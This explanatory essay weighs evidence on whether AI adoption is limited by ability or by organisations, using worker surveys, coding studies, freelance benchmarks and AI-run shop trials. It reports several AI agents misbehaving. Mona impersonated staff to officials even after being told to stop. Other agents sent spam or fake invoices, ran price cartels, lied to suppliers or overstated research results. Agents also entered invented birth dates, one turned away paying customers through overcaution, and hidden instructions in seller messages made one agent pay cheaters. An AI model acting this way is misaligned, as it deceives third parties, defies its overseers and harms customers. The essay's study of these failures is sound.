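Surveys of firms give very different figures for AI use depending on the question. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks, and at the start of 2026 a little under a fifth said yes. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that about 70% of firms used AI. Neither figure measures how much of a firm's work involves AI.

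Hours of use are more informative. The executives in the second survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter of them didn't use it at all. If AI doubled what someone got done in those 1.5 hours, it would add less than 4% to their output for a 40-hour week, so it is unsurprising that more than 80% of the firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

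Younger firms were more likely to use AI, which fits the organisational explanation, although young firms also tend to do more of the computer work that AI is good at. The low hours fit either explanation. An executive might use AI for 1.5 hours a week because she hasn't changed her habits, or because it is useful for only 1.5 hours of her work. To tell which explanation is right, we need to know what happens when people use AI heavily.

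### Programmers who doubled their output

Many programmers use AI heavily, and they leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it. Developers could use commercial AI tools without a spending limit.

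The company reached its target only in the tenth month, when active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 before the announcement. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Output rose by only about 12% at first, then kept rising as developers used AI more. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5 by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came from a company-wide trend that they could not confidently attribute to AI.

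Developers don't seem to have gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, for example, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk it. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The additional code then had to get through review. The company was also growing, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The company responded by moving much of the work to AI reviewers:

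| Share of pull requests | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

Pull requests written by AI still took about 20% longer to go from first human review to a decision. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues caution that this measure would miss defects that appear later and code that becomes harder to maintain.

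Ten months is a long time for a company with keen managers and unlimited AI budgets, and He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry. The delay also fits the productivity J-curve, in which benefits arrive after a period of learning and reorganisation. But it was far shorter than the decades that electrification took, and the company rebuilt its review process without waiting for a new generation of managers.

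The study can't show whether developers produced more because they had learned to use AI, because the AI had improved, or both. Three new models came out while the developers were gaining experience, and the company's records don't show which model anyone used. He and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of each release, but when they tested a made-up release in a month without a real one, the estimated effect was just as large.

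Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, too little to distinguish from no effect. McElheran and colleagues similarly found that older American factories suffered most from adopting AI. Old code is hard for an AI partly because the reasons for its design are often known only to people who have left. Better records or an AI that learns better could remove this obstacle too.

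### From writing code to releasing it

A merged pull request is not yet a product that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the work beyond that stage, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It compares developers who started using AI with similar ones who hadn't, and counts commits, which are saved changes to code. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work by themselves.

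Most of the gain disappeared before the software was released. For the later stages, MIT Sloan reports 50% more projects but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to the steps done by people, which in most software teams include deciding what to build, checking that it works and approving it for release.

They summarise this with an "elasticity of substitution", which measures how easily one input can replace another. A value of zero would mean that AI could not replace human effort at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25, which is low. In the standard formula, if the two inputs matter equally at the start, this gives

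output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

where both inputs and output start at 1. If AI effort triples and human effort stays the same, output rises by about 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. If human effort also doubled, output would rise by about 131%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show how a large gain in coding can become a small gain in releases.

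Demirer and colleagues' estimate reflects how people and AI divided the work at the time. If AI takes over a human step, that step no longer holds back the rest. Firms can apparently hand over reviewing fairly quickly, since the company in He and colleagues' study did so within months. Deciding what to build may be harder to hand over, since OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, according to TechRadar. So the human bottleneck comes partly from habit and partly from missing ability.

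Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. Neither slow adoption nor missing abilities explains why usage did not rise. People have limited time for apps, and somebody who tries a new calendar usually stops using the old one. An agent that could write and release perfect software by itself would face the same limit.

### Paid jobs with nothing to reorganise

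The freelance projects in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* remove most of the organisational obstacles to using AI. The agent gets the client's brief and files and only has to deliver the work, so slow managers, old databases and licensing rules can't explain a failure. The index excludes projects that required physical work or direct contact with the client. The included projects took professionals an average of 28.9 hours, with a median of 11.5.

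AI still fails most of the time, although the best pass rate has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety describes an earlier architecture project in which GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a crude, untextured mass.

The cost also helps explain why clients don't hand such projects to AI. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. At a pass rate of 15.8%, a client who paid the full amount for every attempt would spend about $950 for each acceptable result, while the professionals charged $633 on average. The client would also have to check which results were acceptable. An AI judge wouldn't help much, because the one the Center for AI Safety built passed two to three times as many of the newer models' projects as the human judges did.

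Where AI can do the work, freelance clients have responded quickly. They can stop posting jobs without reorganising anything. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 2.2 million projects posted on the freelance site Upwork in 2025, which found 32% fewer writing projects and 20% fewer translation projects. Upwork told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by another 29.3%.

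AI replacing beginners can't be the only cause, since Upwork's whole market shrank by 19.1% in the same half-year. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, written with Upwork, also reports larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Still, a fall of a third in writing jobs would be hard to explain if people always needed many years to change their habits. Upwork's clients probably apply a lower standard than the judges of the Remote Labor Index. Someone who needs a product description may accept a slightly worse one that costs almost nothing.

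### Longer tasks and harder judgments

METR's time horizons have risen much faster than the Remote Labor Index. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes at 50% success. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought this was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

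The newer estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks long enough that the best models fail at them.

METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those capabilities as also getting harder to measure. Models did well on work that a computer can check and worse on work where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

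A programmer can usually run code to see whether it works, while a manager who chooses the wrong product may not find out for a year. AI companies train their models largely on problems with checkable answers. They have much less to train on when the answer is slow to arrive or people disagree about it.

The Remote Labor Index results also show why a longer time horizon may not lead to more useful work. METR's method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. That holds reasonably well for software, but on the index the pass rate did not fall as projects got longer. AI could produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but it failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A firm that wants to replace an employee needs AI to do nearly all of that person's tasks, including the short ones.

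AI seems to be improving more evenly at office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. Performance mostly rose gradually across the whole range of tasks, with little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow groups of them. If AI's abilities grow this way, adoption would be gradual even if every firm reorganised overnight, so gradual adoption is not good evidence that organisations are slow to adapt.

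### AI labs as their own customers

AI labs get the newest models first, employ experts in using them and would profit greatly from having AI do their research. If AI still doesn't do most of that work, missing abilities are a more likely explanation than slow adoption.

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up 62% in a month. When the company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. Like OpenAI's researchers, the developers in He and colleagues' study had no spending limit, but they each used about $856 worth of Anthropic's Claude Code in April, so OpenAI's median researcher used roughly 60 times as much.

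Even so, OpenAI describes people as central to its research. Between August and October, its agents succeeded at an estimated 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure. The tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time are also much shorter than METR's tests would imply. In those tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached that success rate on tasks of about four hours, while Naam calculated 16 minutes for agents inside OpenAI and nine minutes for those inside Google. This is partly because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes newcomers, not experienced employees, but the agents also lack knowledge that those employees have.

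Some evidence suggests that habits are slow to change even at OpenAI. The heaviest tenth of its researchers used at least $23,000 worth of AI a day in October, almost ten times the median, and their use had doubled in a month. Some of them probably had work that suited agents better. But all the researchers had access to the same models, so others could probably have used AI more.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind found in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The lab's index of capabilities had risen steadily. The lab attributed an unusually strong new model to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

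Less than two months later, the DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported this from a November interview. Kavukcuoglu may have had newer results, but he had an interest in making his models sound impressive. His claim and the October findings could both be true, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could be doing much of the work while progress continues at its old pace. The October findings rest on measurements, so they deserve more weight on whether progress had sped up by then.

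In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on the hardest part of AI research. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew about the method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task. Slow adoption doesn't explain these results, because no manager or old process held the models back.

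Epoch AI is also keen to use AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The main evidence on the other side is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. But Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the increase to faster growth in spending and other inputs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up, but that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks before publication. Outsiders might have learned from that analysis which human steps still limit a company that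 wants to automate everything. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the missing evidence could have helped competitors.

The labs' experience and the freelance tests together suggest that AI doesn't yet do whole jobs mainly because it lacks the ability. The labs' experience is weaker evidence about why most firms don't use AI for the many smaller tasks it can already do, because a bank whose staff use chatbots for an hour a week is far from the limits that OpenAI's researchers have reached.

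### Why AI companies don't earn trillions

Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel argues that firms would gladly pay trillions for AI that could do the same work. In December 2025 he wrote that the AI labs' revenue was only about one ten-thousandth of those wages because the models were nowhere near as capable as human workers.

His figure for wages is plausible. The world produces somewhat more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, and workers receive about half of that. If knowledge workers get a third or more of all wages, they earn around $20 trillion.

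But he overstated the gap. One ten-thousandth of $20 trillion is $2 billion, and OpenAI alone was on course to end 2025 with annualized revenue of about $20 billion, so the gap was closer to three orders of magnitude. It has since shrunk, with Anthropic reporting annualized revenue above $30 billion in April 2026. Even if AI companies together earned $200 billion a year, though, that would be only 1% of knowledge workers' wages, so the correction doesn't weaken his argument much.

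The step from ability to revenue is a bigger problem. A seller can't charge all that a buyer would be willing to pay when rivals sell nearly the same thing, and Patel himself expects competition among AI companies to stay fierce. At $30 an hour, $20 trillion pays for about 670 billion hours of work. If competition pushed the price of an equally good AI down to $1 an hour, the same work would bring in $670 billion. At the $0.10 an hour that Byrnes expects AGI to cost eventually, it would bring in $67 billion, about as much as the leading labs might plausibly earn from much weaker models. Byrnes would answer that people would buy far more labour at that price. That is likely in the long run, but finding the extra work and building the chips takes time.

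AI revenue doesn't include the value users get beyond what they pay. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI was providing American consumers with $172 billion a year of this extra value by early 2026.

High revenue wouldn't prove that AI could replace workers, either. OpenAI's median researcher uses AI at a rate that would cost about $600,000 a year at list prices, assuming 250 working days. If two million people used it at that rate, they would generate $1.2 trillion a year in revenue, and all of them might still be employed. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so few other employers would buy that much, but the example shows that AI could earn more than a trillion dollars a year by making highly paid workers more productive.

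Revenue is therefore decent evidence against the idea that today's models already match human workers and firms have failed to notice. Nothing like a complete AI employee sells for ten cents an hour, and an employer who could get one for even a few dollars would have a strong reason to try it. But revenue is poor evidence about how much of the remaining gap comes from missing ability, since firms that were slow to adopt AI would also spend little. Patel's forecast allowed for a long intermediate period, as he expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without automating all knowledge work. He may expect faster progress now, since Mowshowitz discusses him in *Quickly, There's No Time* among the people who revised their forecasts after METR's report on Anthropic.

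### What would separate the two explanations

A large firm could answer much of this question for its own work with an experiment. Suppose an insurer with 40 similar claims teams gives ten a better model, lets ten redesign their work around the old model, does both with ten, and leaves ten alone. If the better model alone lets teams settle many more claims, missing ability was the limit. If redesign alone has that effect, the limit was how the firm organised its work. If only the teams with both improve, each side has identified a real obstacle, and the speed of change will depend on whichever takes longer to remove.

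New model releases also provide natural experiments, if companies record who uses which model. If ability is the limit, output should jump within weeks of a release at firms that already use agents. If people have to learn and reorganise, output should climb over many months, even when no new model comes out. He and colleagues were almost able to test this, but developers at their company took up each release gradually while also learning to use AI more.

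Results on the Remote Labor Index could clearly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If agents passed 90% of its projects at a fraction of the professionals' price, and firms still bought most such work from people two years later, it would be very hard to explain this by missing abilities. Agents now pass 15.8%, which is too few for this test. New firms could provide evidence for the opposite view, because they have no old organisation to slow adoption. If they used agents that passed most work tests but still needed nearly as many employees per dollar of sales as their older rivals, those tests would be missing an ability that businesses need. Researchers have started to look for such abilities by putting agents in charge of small shops.

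## Whether AI agents can run a business

Most experiments in which AI runs a business come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023. The company puts AI agents in charge of vending machines, a shop, a café and, most recently, firms that the agents invent, and it publishes what goes wrong. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders say they don't want a chain of AI-run shops, but they expect other people to open such shops and would rather run the first ones themselves under close observation.

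### A vending machine in a simulation

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500, a simulated vending machine in San Francisco and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. The agent pays $2 a day for the machine, looks for suppliers online, orders by email, sets prices and chooses what to stock. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. A full run takes 3,000–6,000 messages, and the agent has to keep track of what it has ordered and promised throughout.

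The best score doubled in nine months. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, well ahead of its rivals, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. By November Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The models cost little to run compared with what they earned. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of a simulated year at $810 for Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, which still made $14,428.

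A skilled person would do much better. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The leading score has been rising by about $822 a month, and at that rate agents would take nearly five more years to reach the human figure. But there is no particular reason for that rate to stay constant, and a model that bargained much better could close a lot of the gap at once.

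Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, came twelfth, with $9,628. It recognised the test and remembered reading that each product had a set sensitivity to price. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap. It placed small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more than necessary. Andon Labs thinks excessive caution explains only part of the poor result. But a score that depends on what a model believes about its testers is an uncertain guide to how it would run a real machine.

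The simulation also leaves out a hard part of retail, which is that a real shop may have no set of prices and products that makes money. In the simulation there is always one, because customers buy according to a formula.

### Anthropic's office shop

Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, used real goods and real customers. In the first phase, in 2025, a copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet named Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the products, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The Decoder reports that Andon Labs handled the physical inventory.

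Claudius was good at finding unusual products, such as Dutch specialities, but bad at making money. Employees talked it into steep discounts and bought tungsten cubes from it for far less than they had cost. For a while, it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the company's other agents had made a meaningful profit either, even though staff regularly intervened. One agent sold customers credits for future purchases at its happy-hour price, in effect borrowing from them on terrible terms.

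The second phase went much better. Anthropic gave Claudius newer models and better tools, including software for keeping track of customers, and opened more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic reports that weekly losses became rare, but warns of a wide gap between a capable agent and a completely robust one. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, legal problems and manipulation by customers remained serious obstacles. For example, Claudius was ready to agree on a price for onions to be delivered months later, until somebody pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

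A trial at the Wall Street Journal in December 2025 showed how much an agent's success in business depends on its customers. One agent ran a kiosk in the newsroom and another acted as its chief executive, with $1,000 between them. Journalists tried to trick them, and the agent running the kiosk bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. Most shops have fewer customers trying to trick them, but any business that sells online will have some, and once one of them finds a trick that works, others can repeat it against every copy of the same agent.

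### A shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two businesses to the public. An agent named Luna, which runs on Claude, manages a gift shop in San Francisco, and an agent named Mona manages a café in Stockholm. Both have a good deal of authority, but people still do much of the work:

| Business | What the AI decided | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius's machines | Products, suppliers, prices, discounts | Handled the stock, improved the tools, replaced the model |
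| Luna's shop | Goods, prices, logo, whom to hire, shifts, contractors | Signed the lease, obtained permits, employed and paid the workers, stocked shelves, served customers |
| Mona's café | Menu, orders, suppliers, job advertisements, permit applications | Made and served the coffee, coped with wrong orders, employed the baristas, replaced the model |

Luna received $100,000, a company card and an instruction to make a profit. It conducted about 20 job interviews by video call with its camera off, and arranged the security system and rubbish collection, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). After five months just over $60,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, and Andon Labs had paid Anthropic about the same amount for the use of Claude. (Entrepreneur's *They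 Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* puts the shop "down $62,000", which seems to confuse the money lost with the money left.)

Luna is only partly to blame for this, because Andon Labs signed the lease. Rent is $7,500 a month, and five months' rent cost nearly twice what the shop sold. According to the Ukrainian site bzh.life, which cites a Bloomberg article, Luna calculated that the shop needed sales of about $500 a day to break even. It has averaged about $130. Many human managers would also have lost money in that location.

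But Luna made some expensive mistakes of its own. It priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48 when the usual price was $25. It approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs prompted it to look for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Staff at the lab reviewed and carried out the decision. They have also intervened several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law. Kaia Rivera, who works in the shop, told the New York Times that she has to "boss the boss more than in a normal situation."

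Mona, an agent that ran on Google's Gemini, started its café with about $21,000. It arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). Some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also posed as Andon Labs employees in emails to the alcohol licensing office, reasoning that officials would answer a human sooner. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did so again under another employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

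By May the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink, and less than $5,000 of its budget was left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Some of the spending was on setup. But by August the café had spent about $38,000 and taken in about $9,000, according to the Israeli news site ynet. Andon Labs has since moved Mona to an OpenAI model, and the café still loses money. In November it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days Mona's computing cost at least as much as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

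One reason was that Mona stopped ordering fresh food over the summer, after noticing that the café was throwing away unsold pastries. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* describes an empty display case in November, with a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball as the only food on sale. Families and office workers came in at lunchtime, asked for something to eat and left. Mona could easily measure the waste, but the lost sales did not appear in any record.

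Andon Labs attributes much of the mistaken ordering to Mona's limited context window, which is the amount of text a model can process at once. When an old order drops out of the window, the agent can no longer use that information. Luna's lost attendance policy seems to have the same cause. This supports Patel's claim that AI mainly lacks the ability to learn on the job. A new café manager would also order too much bread in her first week, but she would remember the mistake, and the baristas would not have to keep reminding her.

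### Firms that agents invent themselves

Luna and Mona each took over a business that somebody else had chosen, but in two other trials the agents had to come up with their own. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They made nothing. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had never done, and Bottleneck Labs immediately voided them. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours. The models cost about $2,800 to run, nearly eight times what they spent on everything else.

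Andon Labs set stricter rules for its own version, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the conditions. Each business had an American bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a website and email. The agents could not approach strangers, had to deliver within 24 hours and had to sell something that a customer could not get by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses had lost money after 77 hours:

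| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first in the 77-hour contest because it did the least. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), citing Andon Labs, reports that Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, a conclusion based more on pessimism than on data. Winning a short contest this way does not show whether a model can build a company.

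Fable's result is the most encouraging. It found real customers for same-day funeral programmes and for the energy reports that builders need for permits. Its five businesses spent about $1,711 and brought in $698, a loss of $1,013. All the sales came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on them bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. If Fable had matched the typical rate and the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil, its revenue would have been about $1,640, within $70 of breaking even. That calculation leaves out computing, which Andon Labs did not charge to the businesses. Still, it looks as though better web pages and a few weeks of practice could close the gap.

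The agents also asked people for help, although the rules were meant to exclude human help. Astra filed 21 requests. Neon did more of these tasks itself, but it twice entered an invented date of birth in a sign-up form, which Fable refused to do. Software has no date of birth, so the agents depended on people partly because some websites expect a human customer.

### When agents bargain with each other

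If AI-run firms became common, they would often buy from and compete with each other. Andon Labs tests this in Vending-Bench Arena, a version of its simulation in which several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. In one contest, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In an earlier contest, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel, directed competitors to expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that had run short.

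How an agent treats its rivals can change from one version to the next. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. But Opus 5.5 did lie to suppliers. In one run it multiplied the prices it had paid its old distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the distributor had charged those lower prices. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers, though GPT-6 Astra made more money and never lied. A firm that switches models to save money may therefore end up with a manager whose ethics are quite different, without having chosen that change.

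In 2025, Microsoft researchers simulated a larger market called Magentic Marketplace. Agents for 100 customers looked for purchases such as a restaurant meal with particular dishes, and agents for 300 businesses made them offers. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool showed them only suitable businesses. They usually did worse with more options, because they tended to accept the first offer that looked good enough. As a result, answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. If real customers' agents behaved this way, businesses would compete on speed and have little reason to improve quality.

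Some of the simulated businesses also tried to cheat, by inventing credentials or by hiding instructions for the customer's agent in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted everything they tried. GPT-4o was so vulnerable to the hidden instructions that it sent all its payments to the businesses that cheated. Both models are now old, and newer ones probably resist these particular tricks, but businesses that cheat will also have better models.

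In Anthropic's Project Deal, AI agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each had a budget of $100. Their agents then advertised, haggled and agreed on prices without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

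Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The stronger agents got better prices as both buyers and sellers. People with the weaker agent didn't notice, and rated their deals about as fair as everyone else did. Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference, so people with a weak agent could not make up for it with better instructions.

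The sums were small, but the same kind of advantage could matter a great deal to a business. Many shops keep only a few cents of profit from each dollar of sales. If a stronger agent could buy stock for 5% less, it might double such a shop's profit. A competitor that didn't notice it was getting worse deals would have no reason to get a better agent until its accounts looked bad. This is one way AI-run firms could gain ground on others quite quickly, once AI agents can run a business at all.

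### Whether AI can now run a profitable vending machine

In January 2026 Cotra said that the best model could not yet run a vending machine profitably. This was already out of date in a loose sense, since Anthropic had reported a few weeks earlier that Claudius's machines had mostly stopped losing money. But Anthropic's engineers had spent months improving the set-up, people stocked the machines, and the customers worked for the company that made the model. An ordinary vending business has to pay for its site, restocking and computing, and its customers don't care whether it succeeds.

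None of the trials shows an agent making a profit on those terms. The simulation and Project Vend suggest that a late-2026 model could probably run a vending machine at a profit if people stocked it and helped occasionally. So Cotra's example no longer holds for the decisions involved in a vending business, but it still holds for the business as a whole. The shop, the café and the 15 firms are harder tests, and AI has failed all of them so far.

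These failures are limited evidence of what AI agents can do. Claudius began with a model from early 2025, and Mona started with an older model than it has now. The café kept losing money after Mona switched models, which suggests that the old model was only part of the problem. The café is small, makes fewer than ten sales a day, and may also have a poor location or too many competitors. To find out how much of the loss is due to AI, Andon Labs would need to compare it with a similar café that has a human manager and the same budget.

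Success could be equally misleading. How much profit a business makes depends on who pays for the work that the AI can't do. Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI-run vending machine sells $2,000 worth of goods a month, which cost $1,200:

| Costs counted | Monthly profit |
|---|---|
| Goods only | $800 |
| Also 20 hours of restocking at $25 an hour | $300 |
| Also $70 of computing | $230 |
| Also four hours of an engineer's time, at $100 an hour, to correct mistakes | –$170 |

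An experimenter who counted only the cost of the goods would report a healthy profit, even though the business would show a loss once all costs were included. Novelty could also add to the apparent profit, since some people will buy a candle because an AI chose it but probably won't do so again.

The engineer's time could cost less per machine. If an operator ran 100 identical machines and the same four hours of work corrected a mistake in all of them, that work would cost $4 per machine, and each machine would make $226 a month. This is a small-scale version of Patel's argument about copying. It works only if the machines make the same mistakes. If each has its own trouble with a local supplier or a broken lock, the operator needs 100 times as much help. Trials of a single shop can't show which is the case, so a test with many copies of one agent would be much more informative.

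### From running a shop to building a firm

In the second picture of AI at the start of this debate, AI agents set up, manage and expand an insurance company. Running a gift shop is much easier. Luna did not have to persuade anyone to invest $100,000, and Andon Labs chose the street, signed the lease and owns the company. Luna did apply for credit, according to bzh.life, but Andon Labs has paid for everything important. Anthropic, not Claudius, decided to expand to London.

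A founder has to judge whether anybody wants a product before it has any sales. She has to convince lenders, suppliers and early employees that the firm will still exist in two years, and decide which losses are an investment and which are a reason to stop. She learns only later whether these judgments were right, and METR found that models are worst at work of that kind. Mona's empty display case is a small example. Astra's decision to do almost nothing is another, because most new firms lose money at first and a founder who can't tolerate that won't start one.

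Some human founders choose the goal, raise the money and take responsibility, and leave much of the rest to agents. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) describes a start-up that has a drug in animal testing and no employees. It also describes two founders in Helsinki who let an agent coordinate the construction of a laboratory on a budget of roughly $500,000. The agent buys the instruments and instructs the contractors, which it can do because the founders had already built two such laboratories and recorded what they learned. Firms like these may affect the economy sooner than firms with no person in charge, because they need fewer of the abilities that agents lack.

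### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would charge an AI-run firm for everything it uses, including rent, the market wage for every hour of human work and the list price of its computing. Computing for Luna's shop cost about $4,000 a month, which is probably less than a full-time manager would cost in San Francisco but equals all of the shop's revenue.

The experimenters would also record each time somebody rescued the agent and how long it ran between rescues. An engineer reminding the agent of its own policy would count as a rescue, but a barista making coffee would not, because human managers depend on baristas too. Three days is far too short for this test. The harm from Mona's decision about fresh food built up over months, and a firm can look profitable for a long time while it neglects repairs or upsets its suppliers. A year without a rescue would be good evidence that an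 agent could run a simple business, and a year is also long enough for the novelty to wear off.

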